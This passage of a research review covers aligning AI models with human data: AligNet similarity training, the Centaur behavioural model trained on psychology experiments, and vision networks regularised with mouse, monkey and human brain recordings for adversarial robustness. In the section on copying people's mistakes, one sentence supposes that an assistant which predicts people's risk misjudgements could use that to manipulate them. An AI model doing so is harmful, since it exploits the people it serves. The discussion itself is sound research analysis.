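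Rajabi and colleagues tried to identify from an EEG recording which of 200 pictures a person was looking at. They trained a network to map the recording into a vision model's representation, then picked the image whose representation was closest. Replacing DINOv2, a widely used vision model, with its DreamSim version raised accuracy from 20.6% to 41.9% (guessing would give 0.5%). Models transformed with gLocal did about as well as unaligned ones. The researchers' explanation is that each picture appeared for only a tenth of a second, so the EEG mostly captured first impressions such as shape and colour, while the judgments behind gLocal reflect slower thinking. This is plausible, but most of DINOv2's gain disappeared when the decoder was tested on a new person, with accuracy of 10.2% for the DreamSim version and 9.3% for the original.

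### AligNet: from 1,854 pictures to ten million triplets

A linear transformation can only stretch, rotate and shift an existing representation. Fine-tuning the whole network could reorganise the representation more deeply, but a typical vision model has tens of millions of weights or more, and THINGS has only 1,854 pictures. Lampinen and Greff report that large models quickly overfit to these pictures and lose many of their earlier skills.

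*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) introduced AligNet, a method that gets around this by using the human answers to train a teacher model. The teacher can then answer as many new questions as needed.

The teacher was SigLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. The researchers froze it and fitted a linear transformation of its output to THINGS, with a penalty like gLocal's for changing the output too much. They used a statistical model's estimates of how likely people were to give each answer, rather than single answers, so that the teacher would also learn which triplets people find difficult. Its accuracy on THINGS test questions rose from 44.2% to 61.7%. Guessing would give 33.3% and the noise ceiling is 66.67%, so the teacher moved from a third of the way to 85% of the way between them.

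The researchers then used the teacher's representations to sort about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters. They drew ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's three probabilities for each triplet. Students trained on random triplets learned new categories substantially less well than students trained on these.

Finally, they fine-tuned existing vision models, the students, to reproduce these probabilities. The students had been pretrained in different ways, including on labelled photographs, captions and unlabelled images. The loss was the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the student's, plus a penalty for moving the student's weights far from their starting values. If the teacher gives the starfish 67%, a student that gives it 100% makes the same choice but still incurs a loss because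 its probability is too high.

A longer preprint under the same title, by Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), compares AligNet with two alternatives. The first was fine-tuning a model directly on THINGS. In almost every setting they tried, this made the model worse than before at learning ImageNet categories from one example, and it matched people's THINGS answers less well than AligNet did. The second was a control in which the students learned from SigLIP without the transformation fitted to THINGS. These students learned from a strong vision model but not from any odd-one-out answers, so the difference between them and the AligNet students measures what the human judgments added.

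### Agreement with people

To test the students, the researchers collected a new dataset called Levels from 473 people. Each triplet contains three pictures from different categories, three from the same category, or two from one category and one from another. Five people answered each triplet, and a model's answer counted as correct if it matched the majority. The table shows the results, as percentages, for an ordinary image classifier and for DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled images.

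| Triplet | Agreement between people | Classifier, original | Classifier, control teacher | Classifier, AligNet | DINOv2, original | DINOv2, control teacher | DINOv2, AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three categories | 61.9 | 36.1 | 56.2 | 67.7 | 57.4 | 49.4 | 68.6 |
| One category | 65.9 | 46.0 | 57.0 | 60.0 | 57.7 | 55.3 | 62.2 |
| Two from one category, one from another | 89.2 | 88.7 | 91.7 | 94.0 | 89.7 | 88.5 | 93.5 |

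On triplets from three categories, the original classifier was barely better than chance. It gained 32 points with AligNet, but the control teacher also produced a 20-point gain, so the human judgments account for about 12. The control teacher made DINOv2 worse on every type of triplet, so DINOv2's gains with AligNet depended entirely on the human judgments. Both models also improved on triplets from a single category, even though THINGS contains almost no information about those. The researchers suggest that this improvement came from combining the teacher's own knowledge of fine detail with the broad human categories.

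Except on triplets from a single category, the AligNet models agree with the majority more often than people agree with each other. Their scores there exceed the noise ceiling, which is supposed to be the best score any model could reach. This is possible because the human score compares one person with the majority of the other four, and one person's answer is noisy. A model that always gives the most popular answer has no such noise. Suppose that 70% of people would pick the cat in some triplet and 30% would pick the fox. A model that always picks the cat will match the majority of five people about 84% of the time. A randomly chosen person will match the majority of four others only about 61% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties. So a score above the human figure means that the model predicts the average person well, not that it judges similarity better than people do.

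Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested two general-purpose models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both now out of date. On triplets from three categories, they scored 55.0% and 61.3% respectively, below every AligNet model. On triplets from a single category, Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored 61.3%, but this was within the AligNet range of 58.9% to 62.9%, so AligNet's clearest advantage over it was in broad categories.

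The students also became uncertain about the triplets that people found hard. The researchers measured a model's uncertainty by how evenly it spread its probabilities over the three answers, and compared this with how long people took to respond. For triplets from three categories, the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.18 for the original models and between 0.48 and 0.51 for the AligNet models. This is good evidence that the students learned more than a list of correct answers, because neither they nor the teacher had trained on response times. Disagreement among the five people who answered each of these triplets correlated at only 0.33 with their response times, probably in part because five answers give only a rough measure of disagreement.

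AligNet training rearranged the models' internal representations of pictures to better match the categories people use. Lizards, which the original classifier had placed close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds, moved close to other animals. In a follow-up experiment, 49 people rated the similarity of picture pairs on which the AligNet classifier and the control disagreed most. All 49 gave higher average ratings to the pairs that the AligNet classifier treated as more similar. But the participants had instructions to judge content and ignore superficial visual features, which the control seemed to rely on. Different instructions might have produced a closer result.

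A more human-like arrangement of broad categories may also make a model easier to understand. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found that the two were correlated across six existing vision models, which is weak evidence that one causes the other.

### New tasks and unfamiliar pictures

The most demanding test of learning was one-shot classification, in which the researchers froze each model, trained a simple classifier on its representations with one labelled picture per category, and tested it on new pictures. AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. One of the largest gains was in DINOv2's accuracy on breeds of cats and dogs, which rose 2.7-fold.

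The human judgments made a small, fairly consistent contribution to this benefit. Across a larger set of 110 combinations, the AligNet students beat the control students in 80. The difference was statistically significant, but much smaller than the difference between the AligNet students and the original models. Muttenthaler and colleagues attribute the one-shot gains "in large part" to the teacher and the distillation method.

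AligNet also improved every model on all four BREEDS benchmarks, which test out-of-distribution robustness. In these, a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that most classifiers get wrong, AligNet raised accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points. Still, the ordinary classifier recognised only 15.2% of these photographs after AligNet, and a SigLIP student recognised 37%. In a robustness survey that the preprint uses for comparison, a model pretrained on captioned images recognised 50% without any similarity judgments, so the choice of pretraining probably matters more than AligNet.

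The published comparison of the two teachers covers one-shot learning but not BREEDS or ImageNet-A, so nobody can tell how much of the robustness gain is due to human data. The preprint argues that the human data matters more for BREEDS, because some students outperformed the teacher on one of the benchmarks. A model trained from random weights on only AligNet's triplets also did about as well as the pretrained students on two of the benchmarks. This is suggestive, but each triplet carried information from both SigLIP and people, and only comparing the two teachers on the untested benchmarks could separate the effects.

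SigLIP students lost a little accuracy on blurred or noisy pictures and on drawings and sculptures, although the average across all models rose by one to two points. SigLIP 2, a newer and stronger model, still gained in most of the one-shot and BREEDS tests, but the effect was negligible or negative on variants of ImageNet. Bigger classifiers gained more from AligNet than smaller ones, so size alone doesn't remove the benefit. Better pretraining might remove it, and vision models have improved since these experiments. These tests use natural photographs, artworks or general image damage, so they don't measure adversarial robustness.

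### Similarity that depends on context

THINGS and AligNet treat the similarity of two pictures as fixed, but people's judgments change with what else they are looking at. In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) give the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model that ignores context groups the canoe with the cart, since both are vehicles, and picks the dog as the odd one out. Next to a picture of a deer, the horse matters more than the cart, and people pick the canoe instead.

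Their model uses the context picture c to change how it compares the others:

s_ij|c = x_iᵀ A_c x_j

Here x_i and x_j represent the two pictures, and A_c is a matrix that a small network computes from the context picture. If A_c were the identity matrix, this would be the ordinary dot product. When the context picture shows a deer, A_c can give more weight to the features animals share and less to those vehicles share. The three similarities then go through the same softmax as before.

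This improved accuracy by up to 15% over a version that ignored context, and it helped all six models tested, including three already fine-tuned with AligNet. But the test's design almost guaranteed some improvement. In the original experiment, people saw eight pictures around a central one and chose the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues combined those two with a picture the person had not chosen, and counted the unchosen picture as the odd one out. The right answer depends on the central picture, which the version without context isn't given. A tougher comparison would be a simple rule that leaves out whichever picture is least like the central one.

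The underlying point is still sound, and it matters beyond pictures because, as Born and colleagues note, developers increasingly use models in place of human raters. If people's judgments depend on context and a model's do not, the model will misjudge some cases no matter how many judgments it has trained on.

### Values remain untested

In these experiments, people said which pictures were alike, and the researchers scored the models on matching those answers and on naming, finding or separating objects. The experiments did not measure what anyone values, because nobody had to say whether one outcome was better than another and no model had to choose between a helpful action and a harmful one.

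It is also unclear whether the method would work as well on moral concepts. AligNet learns from pooled answers, which is reasonable when the question is whether a fox is more like a cat or a starfish. When the question is whether an embryo is more like a child or a tissue sample, the disagreement between people is the important part, and a model trained on pooled answers would reduce it to a set of percentages. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that representations may differ between people and cultures, and that it may not be desirable to copy human judgment perfectly, because human judgment contains flaws and contradictions. The participants in Levels were all fluent in English and aged 18 to 50.

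Muttenthaler and colleagues expect similar problems in language models, which mostly learn to distinguish between likely next words and may learn less about how more distant concepts relate, but they did not test this. Other researchers have collected similarity judgments about moral actions, which bear more directly on value alignment. Researchers could also adapt AligNet's control to test directly whether human similarity judgments help a reward model predict new value judgments. They would train two reward models on the same preference labels, starting one from a representation fitted to similarity judgments and the other from a representation distilled without them.

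## Experiments that fit language models to behaviour in psychology studies

Odd-one-out answers record how people group things. Many other psychology experiments record choices with something at stake, even if only points in a game. For example, people choose between gambles, or between less money now and more money later. These choices depend partly on what people want, so they are closer to values than similarity judgments are, but they also include people's mistakes.

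### How an experiment becomes training text

To train a language model on an experiment, researchers write out each participant's session as plain text, including the instructions, what the participant saw and did, and what happened next. One experiment offers six gambles whose payoffs depend on the colour of a ball drawn from a jar. For 4 points, a participant can check what one gamble would pay for one colour. Here is a round, reworded from a transcript that Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) published in the preprint *Centaur*:

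> The jar holds 50 pink, 19 red, 15 black and 16 maroon balls.
> You press **Q** and type **pink**. This would pay −105 points.
> You press **E** and type **pink**. This would pay 47 points.
> You press **H** and type **pink**. This would pay 91 points.
> You press **H** and type **stop**. The ball is maroon. You earn −16 points.

The model is trained to predict only the parts in bold, which the participant produced, using the same kind of loss as a reward model. The instructions and payoffs don't count towards the loss, but they are part of the model's input, along with the participant's earlier rounds. The model could learn, for instance, that this person checks only the most common colour and never looks at half of the gambles.

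The text doesn't label choices as wise or foolish, so if a participant takes a bad gamble, the model learns to predict that gamble.

### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, transcribed 160 experiments in this way. Their dataset, Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people, in tasks that include gambling, memory and category learning. It also includes the THINGS odd-one-out answers, with the objects' names in place of the pictures.

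They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on data from 90% of the participants and called the result Centaur. They froze Llama's own weights and trained small added matrices, called adapters, which have 0.15% as many parameters as Llama. One pass through the data took about five days on a single GPU, and longer training led to overfitting.

Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with the original Llama and with 14 specialised models, mostly from psychology. One of these was based on prospect theory, which describes how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities. The table shows each model's average loss as the typical probability (a geometric mean) it gave to the choice a person made.

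| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the training experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | None available |

The second test used the two-step task, in which a first choice usually leads to one of two places and a second choice there may win a reward. In the training data, players took spaceships to planets, and in the test they rode magic carpets. The third test used three slot machines. Psych-101 had experiments with two machines and with more than three, but none with exactly three. The specialised model was barely better than guessing on this test, so it was easy to beat. The last test used questions based on a law school admission exam, and Psych-101 had no experiments on logical reasoning.

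With new participants, Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment, but the comparison favoured it in one respect. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists typically fit a specialised model to each participant, whereas Binz and colleagues fitted each model with one set of parameters for everyone. Centaur, however, could adapt to a participant by reading the earlier part of the session.

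The preprint suggests that access to a person's other choices mattered. Binz and colleagues had Centaur predict each choice without that access in two experiments, one on gambles and one on money now or later, and it did only about as well as the specialised models. Its advantage in those experiments therefore came from adapting to the individual during the session, which is useful but is not the same as predicting people's choices better in general.

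Centaur's uncertainty also tended to be higher when people took longer to decide, although it was not trained on response times. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the uncertainty is calculated from the probabilities Centaur assigns to choices. People tend to decide more slowly on choices that divide them, so a model that predicts those divisions will tend to be more uncertain on the slower choices.

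### The match with brain activity

Binz and colleagues also tested whether training on behaviour had made the model's internal activity more like the brain's. They used the internal activity of Centaur and Llama to predict existing fMRI recordings of 94 people playing the two-step task. Centaur's predictions were more accurate than Llama's, with a correlation that peaked at about 0.37.

In the preprint's breakdown by region, Centaur predicted brain activity most accurately in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand that participants used to press buttons. Binz and colleagues note that Centaur's skill at predicting choices may explain this. Centaur also outperformed Llama in the nucleus accumbens, which is more relevant to values because this part of the ventral striatum responds to reward prediction errors.

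In a second dataset, five people read 1,000 short sentences. Fine-tuning raised the correlation by only 0.007, which was barely significant when the researchers pooled all the layers and not significant in any single layer. So fine-tuning on behaviour made the model's activity somewhat more brain-like during a task it had been trained on, but hardly more so during ordinary reading.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, argue that such matches are easy to obtain. LAPITHS is their framework for judging whether a model that behaves like people also works like them. They asked general-purpose language models to play the two-step task and write down predicted activity levels for 14 brain regions at each decision. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with real recordings.

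However, the prompt included an example of a brain's activity across those 14 regions. If some regions are always more active than others, a model can score well by repeating the example at every decision, without predicting how activity changes from one decision to the next. Centaur's correlation measured those changes, so the two figures are not comparable, as Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge. They also make a stronger, more general objection that a model and a person doing the same task may show related patterns because the task has the same structure for both, even if they solve it differently.

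### Predicting a person and behaving like one

A model can predict people's choices well even if it can't behave like them. Suppose someone plays one slot machine 55 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and plays a different one 45 times. A rule that always predicts the same choice as last time would be right for 98 of the last 99 choices, but if it were used to generate choices, it would never switch machines.

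Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur for this problem by feeding its own choices back to it. In a game with two slot machines, the better machine became the worse one halfway through. Centaur predicted the choices of a simulated learner better than Llama did, but when it played by itself, it adapted to the change less well than Llama, and in some runs it never switched. The simulated learner was a standard mathematical model, so the result is less direct evidence about how well Centaur simulates people.

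The other two tests used human data. In the horizon task, people have either one or six free choices between two machines, and they explore more when they have six. Centaur did not reproduce this difference, although the experiment was in its training data. In a card-sorting test it was not trained on, Centaur also made many more errors than people did, mainly because it kept using old rules or abandoned correct ones.

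This conflicts with the original paper, in which Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play the horizon task by itself and found that it earned about as many points as people (54.1 against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Differences in measurement may explain part of the discrepancy. Binz and colleagues compared total earnings and a fitted exploration parameter, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how often Centaur chose the better machine as the game went on. Two players can earn the same total while making quite different choices, but this doesn't fully explain the disagreement about exploration.

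The distinction matters for alignment because an AI system has to act on its own outputs, without a person's previous choices to guide it.

### Whether the model understands the task

Centaur's predictions may also depend on patterns in the sequence of button presses rather than on the task. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) describes two 2025 studies, by Xie and Zhu and by Liu and Ding, that each altered the prompts in four experiments. Centaur kept most of its accuracy when the researchers removed the instructions or left only the participant's earlier choices.

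Oh and Gobet ran a larger test on 27 experiments, using eight smaller models that they had trained on Psych-101. They measured how much of each model's improvement over guessing remained as they removed information:

| What the model could read | Share of improvement that remained |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| Minimal instructions, with details of what people saw and won hidden | −12% |
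| Minimal instructions and earlier choices only | −26% |

In the third condition, the jar of balls in the example above might be described only as "some balls", and every payoff as "some points". The models then did worse than guessing, so they had been using what participants saw and won, not just patterns in the button presses. However, a model that falls below chance is making confident wrong predictions, and the unfamiliar wording could have caused part of the drop.

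The critics were right that the instructions contributed little. The instructions often state the goal, such as collecting as much treasure as possible. A model may be able to guess that goal from the rest of the transcript, but if it barely uses the stated goal, its predictions could be wrong when the same game has a different one. Liu and Ding also tested this more directly with misleading instructions, but Oh and Gobet did not repeat that test on their larger set.

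Da Pelo and colleagues asked whether matching Centaur's performance requires training on human behaviour. They gave five general-purpose models, including GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, a file about the two-step task and had them choose at each of 300 decisions. The models' average losses ranged from 0.54 to 0.58, compared with 0.51 for Centaur and 0.61 for the specialised psychological model.

However, the file listed which choices would pay off in each trial, information that no human player had. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed it, the losses of the two models they retested rose to 0.67 and 0.69, close to the 0.69 of random guessing. The original result is therefore weak evidence about whether an ordinary language model can predict people as well as Centaur does. The comparison was also inexact because the researchers estimated the models' probabilities from repeated answers, while Binz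 and colleagues read Centaur's directly.

Da Pelo and colleagues' theoretical argument does not depend on this experiment. They list four features of human learning in the two-step task and find that Centaur has only one, the ability to keep earlier events available. Its weights do not change as it plays, its memory has no human-like limits, and it does not explicitly calculate where each first choice is likely to lead. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) similarly calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition.

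Binz and colleagues partly concede this point, since they describe turning Centaur into a unified theory of the mind as the next step. Binz also told Whalen, in *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior*, that the model "needs to be externally validated by the research community". Their most relevant later evidence is in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), which uses a larger dataset called Psych-201. It reports that Centaur predicted behaviour in experiments outside its training set better than Llama did, by 0.28 standard deviations on average. This modest gain supports the claim that Centaur generalises, but it doesn't answer Namazova and colleagues, because it is another test of prediction.

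### Other data and smaller models

Several groups have applied the same idea to other records of behaviour, and Oh and Gobet describe three of the resulting models. Be.FM draws on the behavioural science literature, Socrates on large social science surveys that include respondents' demographic details, and HumanLLM on social media. Surveys and social media posts contain more opinions about politics and morality than slot machine games do, so they probably contain more information about people's values. However, what people say to a researcher or in public may differ from what they think.

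Socrates predicted individuals better when it was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers than when it was trained by imitation alone. Behavioural data in this form resembles preference labels, but the preferred answer is the one that fits a certain kind of person, not the one that an annotator judged better.

Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model to predict people's choices between gambles. The model wrote out its reasoning before each prediction, and this reasoning contributed to its accuracy. The written reasoning could help researchers see why the model made a particular prediction, though a plausible explanation of someone's behaviour may not be the true one.

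Oh and Gobet found that model size matters little for predicting behaviour in familiar experiments. They trained 14 models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters on Psych-101. With large enough adapters, a model with 0.6 billion parameters predicted the behaviour of new participants as well as Oh and Gobet's reproduction of Centaur did, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters.

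Model size mattered much more in 18 new experiments than in the familiar ones. The eight models that Oh and Gobet could compare most fairly gave people's choices a typical probability of 58–60% in the familiar experiments. In the new ones, this fell to 36–45%, with larger models doing better, and only three of the 14 fine-tuned models beat a 14-billion-parameter model with no behavioural training. Much of what the smaller models learned was therefore specific to the experiments in Psych-101.

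More participants would probably not fix this. Each doubling of the training data helped less than the one before, even for the largest model. Oh and Gobet suspect that new kinds of experiments would help more, but they could not test this because they always trained on all 160 experiments.

### Copying people's mistakes

Behavioural data differ from preference labels because they record the answer people would give, not the one they judge better. If four people in ten say that antibiotics help with a cold, a model trained to predict people's answers should give that answer a probability of 40%. Annotators who check the facts would mark it as the worse answer, and a reward model trained on their labels would learn to score it low.

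The two goals already seem to conflict. Binz and colleagues used Psych-201, which covers about 208,000 people and 26 million responses, to compare language models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. This training made the models worse at predicting people, by an average of 0.11 standard deviations for those trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. In Alibaba's Qwen models, the gap for instruction training grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

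These effects were small but appeared in almost every comparison. The assistants' top predictions also matched people's choices less often, so the difference was not only that the assistants were more confident. The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct reasoning overwrites the biases and shortcuts that models pick up from human text. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, becoming less like people is partly an improvement.

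However, some departures from the textbook answer are not mistakes. One participant in Psych-101 preferred $500 immediately to $550 in a year. They may have been impatient in a way they would later regret, or they may have needed the money or doubted that the later payment would arrive. The choice alone doesn't show which.

This is less of a problem if developers keep the model of human behaviour separate from the assistant. An assistant that can predict when someone will misjudge a risk could use the prediction to explain the risk better, or to manipulate them. Developers could also use a behavioural model to estimate which preference labels are likely to be mistaken, and give those labels less weight. They would still need a standard for what counts as a mistake. Psych-101 also consists of laboratory tasks, not comparisons of an assistant's answers.

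Current models are also poor at using background information to tailor their predictions to individuals. When Binz and colleagues gave models details such as a participant's age, nationality, education and questionnaire answers, the accuracy of the predictions hardly changed. Psych-101 is also skewed towards people from rich, educated Western societies. An assistant trained on it could easily treat that population's habits as the values of the person it is helping.

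Little direct evidence exists on how this kind of fine-tuning affects a model's values. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur could predict answers in the Moral Machine experiment, which was not in its training data and asks whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. But a model can predict what most people would choose without making the same choice itself.

Centaur also scored higher than Llama on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common human misconceptions, and performed about as well as Llama on other standard benchmarks. So training on human choices did not make it more prone to these misconceptions, perhaps because Psych-101 contains far more games and memory tests than questions about the world. Binz and colleagues did not report whether the fine-tuning changed how Centaur responds to harmful requests or how helpful its advice is.

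## Experiments that fit vision models to neural recordings

Faint pixel changes that make a network misname an object rarely fool people. Several groups have therefore used neural recordings to train vision models to represent images more like a brain does, hoping to make them more robust to these adversarial changes. Most of the recordings come from mice and monkeys, because measuring individual neurons requires surgery. Nearly all come from visual areas, which probably contain little information about what anyone values, so these experiments test robustness rather than value alignment.

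### A penalty based on mouse neurons

Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, used recordings from mice as a regularizer for an image classifier:

L = L_task + α L_sim

Here α is the weight of the penalty, and L_sim compares the network with the mouse brain by adding up the following over pairs of images i and j:

[arctanh(S_ij, network) − arctanh(S_ij, neural)]²

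Each S is a cosine similarity, which compares the patterns of activity that two images produce. It is 1 if the patterns match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The arctanh function stretches the scale near 1 and −1.

Suppose two images have a similarity of 0.8 in the network but 0.2 in the neural recordings. The arctanh values are about 1.10 and 0.20, so the penalty is 0.90², or about 0.80. The same gap between 0.95 and 0.35 gives a penalty of about 2.15. The penalty is therefore especially large when the network represents two images almost identically and the brain does not.

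To measure the neural similarities, Li and colleagues showed mice 5,100 greyscale photographs for half a second each. They recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process images. V1 neurons mostly respond to simple features such as edges.

The raw recordings were too noisy to use directly. A neuron responds differently each time the mouse sees the same photograph, and its activity also depends on where the mouse is looking and how fast it is running. The mice saw 100 of the photographs ten times each, so the researchers could measure the noise. Similarities from single viewings correlated at only 0.39 with the averages over repeated viewings.

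The other 5,000 photographs appeared only once, so Li and colleagues could not average responses to them. They instead trained a small network to predict each neuron's response from the picture, the mouse's pupil and its running speed. Similarities calculated from these predictions correlated at 0.73 with the averages from the repeated photographs, and they became the targets for L_sim. Using the raw recordings as targets improved robustness much less.

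The classifier was a ResNet-18, a standard vision network, trained on small greyscale pictures in ten categories. At the highest level of random noise, it recognised about 50% of the pictures when trained with the neural penalty and about 20% when trained without it. The researchers also searched for the smallest adversarial change to a picture that would make the network misclassify it. The table shows the median size of this change for several versions of the network, measured as the largest change to any pixel on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

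| Training | Smallest change that fools the network |
|---|---|
| No regularizer | 0.0025 |
| Similarities from another vision network | 0.0028 |
| Random similarities | 0.0030 |
| Similarities from mouse V1 | 0.0034 |
| Adversarial training | 0.029 |

The mouse data raised the figure by 36%, but random similarities produced more than half of that gain. The effect was also small in absolute terms. Ordinary image files store brightness in 256 steps, and a change of less than one step per pixel was typically enough to fool even the network trained on mouse data.

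Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, was more than eight times as effective. Li and colleagues point out that it takes a lot of computation and protects best against the kind of change used in training, whereas their penalty was not designed for any particular attack. They suggest combining the two.

### Monkey neurons and human EEG

*Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs Using a Deep CCA Neural Data Regularizer* (Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues, 2022) used V1 recordings from three anaesthetised monkeys. The monkeys saw 956 images 20 times each, and electrodes recorded about 100 neurons per session. Pirlot and colleagues thought it too strict to make a whole layer of an image classifier resemble so few neurons, so they trained two small networks to summarise the classifier's activity and the monkeys' neural activity in ten numbers each. The training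 loss falls as the two summaries become more correlated. The summaries can therefore leave out unreliable neurons.

The method raised accuracy from 47.4% to 52.3% on a set of pictures in 100 categories. However, shuffled recordings, each paired with the wrong image, came within 0.4 percentage points of the same accuracy. Shuffling preserves how strongly the neurons tend to fire but removes the connection to what the monkeys saw, so very little of the gain can have come from how the monkeys' brains represented particular images. The gain was also smaller in a stronger network, ResNet-50, whose accuracy rose from 68.1% to 68.6%.

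Networks trained on the real recordings resisted moderate adversarial attacks better than networks trained on shuffled recordings. Against stronger attacks, they lost most of their advantage over an unregularized network, and a network trained on random numbers eventually did better. Pirlot and colleagues used only the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which alters the image in a single step.

In *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models*, Guo, Choksi and colleagues (2024) described FGSM as quite weak and used stronger attacks. One was projected gradient descent, which alters an image in many small steps and checks the network's response after each. Another, by Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest change that causes an error.

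Guo and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 to name the object in a photograph and to predict the voltage at 17 electrodes over the back of a viewer's head. The EEG recordings came from ten people who looked at 16,540 photographs of objects. The researchers tested 24 designs and trained each one three times for each person, which made 720 networks.

Averaged over a range of strong attacks, the EEG training typically raised accuracy by 1 to 8 percentage points, depending on the design and the attack. Networks that predicted the EEG better tended to gain more, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.61. These correlations are limited evidence because the designs differed in which layers they used to predict the EEG, and that choice could have affected both prediction and robustness.

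Shuffled EEG and random numbers also made the networks more robust. In the most robust design, real EEG helped more than either, so the recordings probably contributed something. But Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the benefit came from the signal's general statistics. It is unclear why those statistics help.

In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment* (2023), Dapello, Kar and colleagues recorded from a later stage of visual processing, using electrodes implanted in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of six macaques. IT activity predicts very accurately which objects a monkey will recognise. The researchers then fine-tuned whole networks to match this activity while preserving the networks' accuracy at naming objects.

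This produced networks that resembled IT to different degrees, which the researchers confirmed using monkeys whose data was left out of the training. The networks that resembled IT more were more robust to adversarial attacks and made mistakes on individual images that were more like people's. These correlations are more convincing than correlations across ready-made networks would be, because the researchers deliberately varied how each network was trained. Still, some training settings could have increased both robustness and resemblance to IT without one causing the other.

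The gains carried over to images with different visual statistics, but not to kinds of object missing from the IT training data. This is a serious limitation for a general-purpose model, which has to recognise thousands of kinds of object. It suggests that the networks learned how monkeys represent particular objects rather than a generally more robust way of processing images.

### Pixels instead of neurons

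V1 neurons respond to simple local features, so two pictures with light and dark patches in the same places should produce similar V1 activity. In *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024) tested how much of Li and colleagues' neural similarity came from this. They calculated the similarity of pictures directly from their pixels, using the same cosine formula, and found a correlation of 0.83 with the neural targets.

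This is higher than the 0.73 correlation between the targets and the averaged mouse recordings, although noise in the recordings would have lowered that correlation. The targets came from a small network that took the picture as input. Such a network may learn to predict only the parts of a neuron's response that depend most simply on the pixels.

Attias and colleagues then removed the neurons altogether. They kept the same loss but replaced each neural similarity with the pixel similarity of the two pictures. This helped against random noise and one type of attack, but not against adversarial images made for another network. A cruder version worked better:

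target = 1 if pixel similarity is above 0.8; −1 if it is below −0.8; 0 otherwise

For example, two nearly identical photographs of a dog might have a pixel similarity of 0.9, which becomes 1. Photographs of a dog and a canoe might have a similarity of 0.3, which becomes 0. A photograph and its negative would get −1. The network therefore learns to represent near-copies the same way and to keep most other pairs unrelated. An adversarial image is a near-copy of the original, so it makes sense that this training would help.

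The thresholded version was about as robust as the neural version to random noise, adversarial images made for another network, and the Boundary Attack, which starts with a heavily altered image and gradually reduces the alteration while keeping the network's answer wrong. Training used 5,000 images by default, but 100 produced some benefit.

Neither version was effective against SimBA. This attack makes small changes one at a time, each to a single pixel or a wave pattern across the image, and keeps those that reduce the network's confidence in the right answer. Adversarial training also beat Li and colleagues' version by a wide margin, as the table above shows, and three adversarially trained networks outperformed the pixel version on pictures with ordinary damage such as blur.

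The mouse recordings most likely helped mainly by indicating which pictures had similar pixels, which a computer can work out from the pictures alone. The pixel-based and neural penalties have similar strengths, share a weakness to SimBA, and both make networks rely more on coarse patterns of light and dark than on fine detail. This does not prove that they work in the same way. Attias and colleagues used attacks that need only a network's outputs, or that transfer from another network. Li and colleagues also used attacks that exploit the network's internal gradients, and the two penalties might differ there.

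This also reveals a gap in the usual control, which is to shuffle the recordings. Shuffling removes all information about the image, including what is available from its pixels. If real recordings work better than shuffled ones, the connection between recording and image matters, but the brain may still have added nothing useful to the image. The same objection applies to the advantages of real recordings in the studies by Pirlot and colleagues and Guo and colleagues, particularly the Pirlot study, which also used V1.

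### Higher visual areas

Pixel similarity should explain much less in areas such as IT. If a dog turns around or moves into the shade, most pixels change, but IT activity changes less because it depends more on what the object is. The pixel control therefore does not directly undermine the results of Dapello and colleagues.

Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) compare early and late visual areas most directly, in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*. They used fMRI recordings of one person looking at 9,841 photographs, most of them three times. For each of seven visual areas, they trained a network to predict the area's response to any picture. They then trained seven ResNet-18 classifiers, each to name objects and to match the predicted responses of one area.

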